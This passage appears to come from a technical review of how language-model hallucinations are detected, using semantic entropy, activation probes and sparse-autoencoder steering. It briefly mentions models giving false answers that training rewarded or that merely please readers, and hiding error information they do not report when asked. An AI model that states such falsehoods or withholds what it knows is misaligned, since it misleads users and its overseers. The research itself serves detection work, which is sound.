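Grouping can also fail. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The method groups answers only if they imply each other, and the year does not imply the full date, so it formed two groups and flagged a correct answer.

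### Longer answers

Two biographies of the same person can agree on some claims and disagree on others. Regenerating a sentence and comparing the versions doesn't work well to detect guessing, because the model may write about the person's family one time and career the next. The versions would then differ even if the model knew all the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a language model to split the text into separate claims and write six questions that each claim might answer. The original model answers each question three times without seeing the claim, giving 18 new answers per claim. For each question, the method computes semantic entropy over the three new answers and the original claim, then averages the six results.

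They tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so they used the discrete version. It had a higher AUROC than simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, which is surprising if models know their own limits well. It also beat P(True), in which the model grades a proposed answer, although P(True) became slightly better once each method had rejected the fifth of claims it scored as most likely to be false. Most of the method's errors came from the question-writing step, because some questions missed the point of the claim. The experiment shows that the method can work on long text, but 45 false claims from one model are too few to estimate precisely how well.

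### The results across 30 tests

The main experiments in the same paper, published in *Nature*, tested six models on five tasks, for 30 combinations in all. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple maths word problems, with 400 test questions from each. The models answered in a single sentence, and GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference. Some of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers left the passages out because the models would have made too few errors to study with them.

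| Method | What it measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten answers over different meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Model's judgement of its own answer, after seeing its other answers and some solved examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of the answers over different wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A probe on the model's final activations | 0.687 |

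Grouping answers by meaning accounts for the gain of 0.10 over naive entropy, since the two methods otherwise use the same kind of information. The advantage was also stable, with semantic entropy averaging between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. P(True) seemed to improve with size, and Farquhar and colleagues expected it to become more competitive for very capable models.

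None of these baselines is the plain probability of a single answer, which Agnimo and colleagues found hard to beat, so the table doesn't show how much answering ten times adds over answering once. Tan and colleagues did compare semantic entropy with output confidence, on errors that changed between samples. Semantic entropy scored higher for all four models on both question sets, by 0.05 to 0.26.

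The 0.790 figure covers all wrong answers, including errors the model repeats each time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, the arbitrary errors it was built to find. But 0.790 is more relevant to users, because a repeated false answer does as much harm as an arbitrary one.

### Errors that don't vary

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their method, that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". They mean misconceptions learned from the training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and false statements that training rewarded. They argue that these have different causes from arbitrary errors and need other remedies. They infer that arbitrary errors were a main kind of error in the models they tested, because the probe did worse than their method even though it could in principle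 have caught the other kinds too.

To measure the difference in detection, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model, one in which all the false answers were consistent errors and one in which they all varied. The table gives the AUROC averaged over trivia and science questions and over the four models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
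|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Output confidence | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Semantic entropy was the best of these methods on varying errors and the worst on consistent ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means that false answers tended to be scored as safer than true ones. This result follows almost directly from the definition of a consistent error, because samples that all agree have an entropy of about zero, while some true answers vary. The drop in the other two rows is more informative because the definition does not guarantee it.

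How much this matters depends on how many errors are consistent. If both columns use the same correct answers, the AUROC over all errors is the average of the two columns, weighted by each type's share of errors. Semantic entropy would score about 0.78, close to the *Nature* result, if a quarter of errors were consistent, and about 0.67 if half were.

The share of errors that sampling can't detect, because the model repeats them consistently, may rise as models grow. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between repeated answers became much rarer with size, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. However, the stable scores in the *Nature* study are some evidence that sampling's ability to detect errors doesn't decline rapidly, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

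Experiments by Simhi and colleagues show that consistent errors need not come from false beliefs. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered about two thirds of the trivia questions, and a third of the questions taken from Google searches, correctly six times out of six. Under other ordinary instructions, some of which asked for accurate answers, the models got about 4% to 12% of the questions they had always answered correctly wrong. For example, Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean when asked directly, but placed it in the Pacific when told to keep its replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision".

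The researchers next measured how certain the models were of these errors, using word probabilities and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, measure and question set, 9% to 43% of the errors were classed as certain. With semantic entropy, the range was 11% to 31% for Mistral and the instruction-tuned versions of all three models.

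These percentages refer only to errors on questions the model could answer, so they amount to at most a few percent of those questions. But they matter for the view that agreement reveals knowledge, because a model that can answer correctly still repeats the same false answer. A 27-billion-parameter model was about as certain of its errors as its 9-billion-parameter counterpart. Methods that abstain when samples disagree did well on errors in general but much worse on errors of this kind.

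The same experiment suggests that rewording the question between samples might expose many of these errors. Each one disappeared under at least one other prompt, so the model's answers differed across prompts even when they agreed across samples. The certain errors under any two prompts overlapped more than chance would predict, but the overlap was still small. With semantic entropy as the measure, between 13% and 27% of the Google searches with a certain error under either prompt had one under both. Farquhar and colleagues propose rephrasing as an extension of their method.

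Another remedy is to use a different model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations. On consistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on that model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.83, and a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's activations had 0.87. Combining the two added less than 0.01. Most of the gain therefore came from a model ten times as large, and someone who can run that model could also ask it the question directly.

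### Whether training makes answers less varied

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that further training makes models repeat the same answers more often, so sampling-based detectors would also lose their signal. Most of these studies concern reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded kinds of output more likely.

The most direct evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), which compared two small Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers sampled 256 responses per question from each model and computed the entropy over the final answers, which for maths is essentially discrete semantic entropy. Entropy dropped noticeably after training at every level of difficulty, including on questions the original model almost never got right. On hard questions, the trained model often concentrated on wrong answers.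 This is the worst outcome for a detector that relies on disagreement, because errors that used to vary have become consistent.

Less variety in a model's answers does not necessarily make guesses harder to detect. If training makes a model repeat its correct answers but leaves its guesses as varied as before, the two become easier to tell apart. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also found that outputs became steadily more alike in meaning and style during reinforcement learning, but the fall in entropy came mainly from examples with high rewards rather than evenly from all examples. That pattern could help a detector if high rewards go to true answers, but not if they go to confident answers that merely please a reader.

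*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) examined the consequences for detection on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All ten answers from the fully trained Qwen3-14B fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for the version that had only learned to predict text. When all ten answers agree, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is true or false, so its AUROC on such questions is 0.5. Output confidence was still weakly informative on them, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

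The size of the effect depends heavily on how developers train the model. The share of questions with a single group was 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, an openly documented model based on Llama. Liu found that in another model, Zephyr, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after the model learned to imitate example answers, and to 4.0% after it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

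These numbers are best treated as rough. Liu, an independent researcher working alone, used small, compressed models and grouped answers mainly by how many pairs of adjacent characters they shared. A model that has only learned to predict text tends to ramble, so some of the variety in its answers may be in wording rather than meaning. The results for longer answers also conflict. In one test of 50 questions, raising the length limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 8%, but in another test of 200 questions, the share was 33.5% at 200 tokens. Questions about misconceptions are also a hard test for any method that relies on disagreement.

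Much larger models still give inconsistent answers after all their training. Kalai and colleagues' check removed many of the errors made by leading models of 2025, which was possible only because those errors changed between two attempts. Reinforcement learning has therefore weakened the signal in some models but has not eliminated it in the strongest ones tested.

Developers could also train models in ways that preserve variety. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that many common training algorithms reduce variety as a side effect, and they propose versions that control it. Models trained with these versions stayed varied and also performed better, so developers have a reason to use them besides detecting hallucinations. Someone who only uses a model can try changing the prompt. According to Liu, a technique called Verbalized Sampling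 recovers about two thirds of the variety that a model had before this training.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior expectation and updates it with each answer. The method can take fewer samples on easy questions and more on hard ones. It matched the AUROC of the original method with 59% of the samples, and was useful even with one. It therefore needs fewer samples to find disagreement where it exists, but if a model has given the same false answer ten times, further samples will probably repeat it.

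## The view that activations reveal errors the answer hides

On this view, a model computes more information about whether its answers are true than it includes in them. Even when it repeatedly gives the same false answer, its activations might differ from those behind a true one. A detector that uses activations could then flag the error from a single run, even if the wording shows no sign of it.

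Several research groups have trained probes that flag false answers well, at least on questions similar to those in the training data. It is much less clear what the probes detect. They may detect information about how the model reached its answer that is found only in that model's activations. Or they may detect only that a question is hard or a name unfamiliar, which another model's activations would show just as well.

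### How a linear probe works

Building a linear probe takes four steps:

1. Have the model answer a large number of questions, often a few thousand.
2. Label each answer true or false, usually by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. Record the activations at one layer and one token of each answer, such as the last token. This gives one list of numbers, h, per answer.
4. Find a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that p = σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for false answers and close to 0 for true ones.

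To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. It then adds a constant and uses the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to turn the total into a probability. Suppose a model had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had weights 0.8, 0.3 and −1 and a constant of −0.2. The total would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives p = 0.65.

A linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B has 8,193 numbers to fit, one weight for each of the 8,192 activations plus the constant. Fitting them doesn't change the model. The weights, w, define a direction in a space with 8,192 dimensions, and the probe measures how far an answer's activations lie along it.

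With that many weights, a probe can easily learn the wrong thing. If most of the false answers in the training set are about chemistry, it may learn to recognise chemistry instead. Researchers therefore test probes on answers they held back from training, and preferably on other topics. Even passing such a test shows only that the activations contain useful information, not that the model uses it when it writes.

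### Early searches for a truth direction

An early and influential detector of this type is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a model needs some representation of truth to predict text well. For example, a writer is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by calling it an old misconception, but to continue without a correction after a true sentence. They also explained that a model might still write a false sentence because it generates one word at a time and can't revise earlier words. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it may have no easy way to finish the sentence truthfully.

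Their data set has 6,084 short statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table, for instance giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Their classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and they always tested it on a topic it had not been trained on.

Half the statements were false, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. With OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, the SAPLMA classifier averaged 71% at the 20th of 32 layers and 64% at the last. Prompting the same model with a few labelled examples gave only 54%. A classifier trained on the activations of BERT, an older and smaller language model, also gave only 54%, which suggests that the wording of the statements revealed little about whether they were true. With Llama 2, SAPLMA's average accuracy rose to 83%.

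However, according to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann found that SAPLMA failed on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France". Azaria and Mitchell had trained it only on affirmative statements, so it might have learned to detect whether the things in a sentence are associated rather than whether the sentence is true. Classifiers trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic worked on both kinds of statement about other topics.

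In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had tried to find truth in the activations without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is present. It then trains a linear probe to give each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the average of

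(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalizes assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. A linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. One result fits the idea of a hidden truth especially well. Adding questions with wrong answers to the prompt lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS remained accurate on the same model's activations (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

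The weakness of CCS is that its loss has no term for truth, so any property that holds for exactly one of the two statements can satisfy it. For example, if every question came with somebody's opinion, "agrees with that opinion" would work as well as "is true". The best-known critique is *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the objection that CCS finds the most prominent difference left after the yes-no wording is removed, and that difference need not be knowledge. CCS also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

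In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark extended the approach with labels by training linear probes to find directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. If a model had one such direction for all subjects, a probe trained on trivia would also catch errors in law or mathematics.

### Where in the answer the signal sits

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested this view on answers that models wrote themselves. They used ten sets of questions and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Mistral and Llama 3 families. The models answered freely, so a question about the capital of Connecticut might get the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Earlier probes usually read the activations at the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad and colleagues instead used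 a language model to find the exact answer within the reply, here "Hartford", and their probes read the activations there.

The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model began to write, and peaked at the exact answer. It rose again near the end of the reply, but not as high. The table gives the AUROC for the two models tuned to follow instructions. The pronoun questions test whether a model works out whom "he" or "she" refers to.

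| Detector | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: pronouns | Mistral: maths | Llama 3: trivia | Llama 3: pronouns | Llama 3: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Output confidence, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, end of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
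| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer was the best detector in every column, but its lead over output confidence varied widely. For Llama 3, its AUROC was 0.32 higher on pronouns but only 0.04 higher on trivia. Output confidence also improved when the researchers used only the tokens of the exact answer. On Mistral's trivia answers, its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.75. So part of the benefit of finding those tokens doesn't require activations.

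Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each set of questions and tested it on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a general truth direction. The researchers counted a reversed signal as a success, so no score could fall below 0.5, and the probes rarely did better on a new task than output confidence, which needs no training. They transferred mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several separate signals of truth, each tied to a skill. A probe trained on trivia may learn to detect that the model failed to recall a name, which would not help it detect when the model misjudges whether a film review is positive.

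The strongest evidence that a model's answers hide something came from another test, in which Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe pick the one it scored as most likely to be right. This helped little when the model usually answered correctly anyway. But it raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points when the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one, or gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often. Where the probe helped, the activations separated right answers from wrong ones better than the frequency of the answers did. Orgad and colleagues suggest this may be because models learn to produce likely text, and the most likely answer is not always the true one.

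In the same study, activations revealed scattered guessing more clearly than repeated errors, which are where sampling most needs help. The researchers trained probes to recognise different patterns of answers across the 30 samples. For questions that drew more than ten different answers, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, they reached only 0.59 to 0.67. Activations do carry some signal about repeated errors, as Tan and colleagues' probes showed.

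### Predicting disagreement from a single answer

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) combined probing with sampling in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. They trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's answers would disagree if it were asked the same question ten times, rather than whether its answer was true.

To build the training set, they recorded the activations for one answer to each question at temperature zero, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups at the threshold that made the scores within each group most alike, and trained the probe to tell the groups apart. The trained probe needs only one answer, or even just the question. Training it doesn't require labels for which answers are true, so one could use questions that nobody has the answers to.

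The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Some of the highest scores came from a set of biomedical questions that included many yes-no questions. These allow few different answers, so a probe could do well by recognising the type of question. Another experiment suggests that the probes also track the model's uncertainty. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on trivia rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy predicted by the probe also fell, although its training set had included no such passages.

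The probe detected false answers slightly less accurately than the method it replaces, semantic entropy computed from ten samples. It was also less accurate than P(True) and naive entropy. On familiar types of questions, it did about as well as probes trained directly on correctness, with average differences in AUROC between −0.02 and +0.03. On unfamiliar types, it did better than those probes for every model, by 0.02 to 0.11.

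Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to learn than correctness because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. A probe trained on correctness may pick up clues that hold only for its training questions. But a semantic entropy probe, like semantic entropy itself, misses errors that the model makes consistently, because its training labels mark them as low entropy.

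### Checking every name and date

The probes described so far give one score to a short answer or statement. Obeso and colleagues built probes that score every token of a long text as the model generates it. The team focused on entities, such as people, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has a clear beginning and end, so a probe can score it as soon as it appears, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

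#### Labels from a model with web search

The training texts came from more than 20,000 prompts asking for long answers on specialised topics, biographies, research with citations, and famous court cases. Many of the prompts asked for as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible, which encourages a model to make some up.

Obeso and colleagues then had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the entities in each answer and check them by searching the web. It labelled each one as supported, not supported, or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail could be mislabelled.

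A human who independently checked 50 entities agreed with the labels in 84% of cases. For a larger test, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Even a perfect probe would therefore get less than a perfect score against these labels. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that this noise limits both training and testing.

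#### A loss that looks for the wrong token

The probe reads activations at 95% of the model's depth, which is the 76th of 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. It scores each token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens.

Training is harder than for short answers because only part of an entity may be wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the final "02", yet the label covers the whole phrase. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

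loss = (1 − ω) × (sum over all tokens of weight × error) + ω × (sum over entities of the error of the highest-scoring token)

The error is −ln of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Suppose a hallucinated entity has three tokens, which the probe scores at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The first part of the loss includes all three errors, which are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11 before weighting. The second part includes only the 0.11, because one high score is enough to flag the entity. If the entity were real, the 0.9 would give an error of 2.30, so every token of a real entity has to score low to keep this part of the loss small.

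During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first, the probe learns from every token, and tokens inside entities count ten times as much as the rest. Later, it can concentrate on the token that reveals the error.

#### Changing the model to help the probe

A linear probe reads a model's activations without changing them. Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. Training adjusts these matrices together with the probe so that the activations separate real entities from invented ones more clearly.

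This can also change what the model writes, but adding a penalty for shifts in its next-token probabilities can limit the change. With such a penalty on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe kept an AUROC of 0.89 on long texts. A judge model preferred the altered model's replies to the original's 52.8% of the time, so their quality did not drop noticeably.

#### The results

The table gives the AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains long factual answers like those used in training. The medical answers and maths problems did not appear in training.

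| Method | LongFact | Medical answers | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence (perplexity) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Spread of next-token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

On LongFact, the linear probe detected 65% of hallucinated entities at a 10% false positive rate and the LoRA probe detected 72%, compared with 39% for semantic entropy and 30% for output confidence. Both probes more than doubled the recall of output confidence, the baseline that needs the least compute. This is a much larger gain than Li and colleagues found on short questions with Llama-3.1-8B. In these comparisons, output confidence does worst on long text, possibly because a low token probability often reflects only a choice of wording.

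Two of the comparisons may favor the probes. For long texts, the researchers computed semantic entropy by cutting the answer off just before an entity and sampling ten continuations, which can differ even when the model has learned the facts. They did not test the method that Farquhar and colleagues designed for long text. They also excluded from the trivia test every question that the model got right in some of five attempts and wrong in others, which removed many borderline cases.

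The focus on entities can also miss false claims about real people, institutions and dates. For example, a scientist and an academy can both be real while the claim that the academy elected the scientist in 1946 is false. The labels sometimes cover a whole phrase in such cases, but most labels are only a few tokens long.

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether asking the model would give the same information. They showed each of two Llama models a sentence from its own earlier answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination. This worked fairly well on trivia, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89, but on long texts the AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.68. Training the models for this task barely helped. The LoRA probes scored single entities, which isn't the same task, but their AUROC of about 0.9 was much higher than the long-text results. On long text, the activations contain information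 about errors that the model does not report even when asked.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports that replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC on LongFact from 0.90 to 0.95 with Qwen2.5-7B. However, the paper's AUROC and accuracy figures are identical, and these are different measures, so at least one set is probably wrong.

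### Probes that work on another model's text

If a probe detected a model's internal uncertainty about its own answer, it should work much better on that model's text than on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models from four families. They trained a LoRA probe on each model, then applied it while that model processed text generated by the other four. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe judged its own model's text.

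The second model only read the text, yet its activations revealed nearly as much about the errors as those of the model that wrote it. This could happen if, for example, a model that has read about many real court cases processes the unfamiliar name of an invented one differently, whether it is writing the name or reading it. Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly capture signs of factuality that different models share.

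Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found that a model's hallucinations may be slightly easier to detect from another model's activations than from its own. They trained classifiers on activations to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. In one comparison, they passed Mistral-7B's answers through SmolLM2, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. The best classifier using SmolLM2's activations had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best using Mistral's own. Guessing would score 0.005 because so few tokens begin a hallucination.

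That difference is too small to show that another model's activations are better in general. It comes from one pair of models, one training run and only 57 hallucinations, and Mistral's own activations did better with the two simplest classifiers. Gupta and Buscaldi present it as preliminary. But it is consistent with the larger study's main finding that reading the activations of the model that wrote the answer gives little or no advantage in these tests.

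### Self-knowledge or the reader's knowledge

Good transfer between models doesn't prove that they lack self-knowledge. Models often fail on the same questions, so a probe that predicts one model's errors could also predict another's. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these two explanations.

One study trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, recorded after each model read a question but before it answered. Some probes predicted whether the same model would answer correctly, and others used one model's activations to predict whether a different model would. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems.

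The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than another model's did, in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage appeared about a third of the way through the layers and grew in later layers, which would fit each model recalling facts differently. On maths, there was no advantage at any depth. Whether a model can solve a maths problem seems to depend on features of the problem that any model's activations reflect.

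On factual questions, models have some private information about whether they will be right, but only a little. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model as a possible outside reader, the three smaller models had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers, and 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layers. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the factual questions to names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their performance, so familiarity with the subject explains much of the signal.

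These probes covered only the question, so they could not detect anything that happens while the model writes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined that stage in models that pass text through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, the activations added little to what question difficulty already predicted, but they could still distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. Since difficulty is the same for those attempts, this suggests that activations also carry some information about how a particular attempt is going.

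If probes mainly reflect what the reading model has learned, a more knowledgeable model should be better at predicting whether an answer is correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found this with two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, although it trained the models to predict correctness instead of using probes. When the models could see the answers, using the stronger model, Qwen, mattered more than having a model judge its own answers. The gain that Tan and colleagues got from probing a larger model is consistent with this.

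A probe based on the reader's knowledge should fail when the reader has learned the same falsehood as the writer. Some evidence supports this. According to Ashuach and colleagues, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a model hallucinates because it recalls incorrect knowledge, its activations look the same as when it answers correctly.

A probe trained to detect correct answers may instead learn to detect which answers the model judges correct, because the two usually match. Lu (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* by collecting cases in which the model confidently either endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Ordinary probes often rated the endorsed wrong answers as more likely to be correct than the rejected right ones. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, the part of the signal that carried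 over between maths and factual questions was tied to the model's judgement, not to correctness.

This result may be compatible with Obeso and colleagues' finding that probes detect far more errors in long texts than the model identifies when asked. Lu chose cases where the model's judgement was confident and wrong, whereas on ordinary text a probe may recover that judgement more reliably than a yes-or-no question does. If so, probes should help most with errors the model would identify if it judged each detail separately, and least with false statements it has firmly learned.

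The transfer results also have a practical use, since a customer of a closed model could pass the model's text through an open model and run a probe there. However, the five models in Obeso and colleagues' transfer test were all open and had at most 70 billion parameters. A stronger closed model may state true facts that the open model never learned, and the probe could flag them as invented.

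## The view that errors come from a mechanism that can be found and changed

A probe can flag a false answer without showing what caused it. On a fourth view, many false answers come from a mechanism in the model that determines whether it answers a question or declines. Hallucinations happen when this mechanism fails to make the model decline a question it can't answer. Researchers who understood the mechanism could check it before the model writes anything. They might also be able to change it so that the model declines instead of guessing, or even gives the right answer.

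Researchers have found parts of a mechanism that produces errors in several models, and they can make these models guess or decline to answer by changing those parts. Correcting a wrong answer has proved much harder.

### Sparse autoencoder features

On the usual account, a single activation responds to several unrelated things, so looking at activations one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that breaks a model's activations down into features. Each feature is a direction in the activations that tends to stand for one concept, such as basketball or an apology. The autoencoder has tens of thousands of features available but typically uses only a few dozen for any one token:

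x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations, each d is the direction of one feature, each a measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing x inaccurately and for every feature it uses, so most of the a's are zero.

Suppose a model had only three activations, with values 3, 2 and 2. If a "basketball" feature had the direction (1, 0, 1) and an "unfamiliar name" feature had the direction (0, 2, −1), the autoencoder could decompose the activations into 3 × basketball + 1 × unfamiliar name. Steering changes this mix while the model runs. For example, adding the unfamiliar-name direction twice more changes the activations to 3, 6 and 0, and the model computes its next token from these new values.

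Unlike a probe, the autoencoder learns its features without labels. People name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it, so a description such as "unfamiliar name" is an interpretation.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that show whether a model recognises a name. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, complete statements about these entities, such as where a player was born or who directed a film. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. Some labels will be wrong, since a model can correctly guess a song's genre, but a rough division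 is enough for this method.

They recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's separation score for known entities is the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do. A feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75. The score for unknown entities reverses the subtraction.

To find general features, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score across four entity types: players, films, songs and cities. A feature that scored 0.5 on all four would therefore rank above one that scored 0.9 for players and 0.1 for songs. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. One of these features is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and its counterpart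 is active on "Wilson Brown" (an invented player) and "20 Angry Men".

As a further test, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The models included Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had found similar features.

| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
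| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The features respond in the expected direction, but on their own they would be poor detectors of new songs. In the Gemma models, the unknown-entity feature missed almost half of the new songs, perhaps because song titles often reuse familiar phrases.

Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.07) between these features' activity and the probability of the token in ordinary web text. This suggests that the features don't just measure how predictable a name's tokens are, as "James" is after "LeBron".

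The features do not show whether what the model has learned is true. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extended the experiments beyond English and found shared entity features in layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering worked on this false claim as it did on true ones.

### Steering a model to decline or to guess

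Google trained the autoencoders on the version of Gemma 2 trained only to predict text. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the same features affect the chat version, which Google trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and added the unknown-entity direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message.

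Gemma 2 2B then declined almost 100% of the questions for all four types of entity. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly. In one example, it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown.

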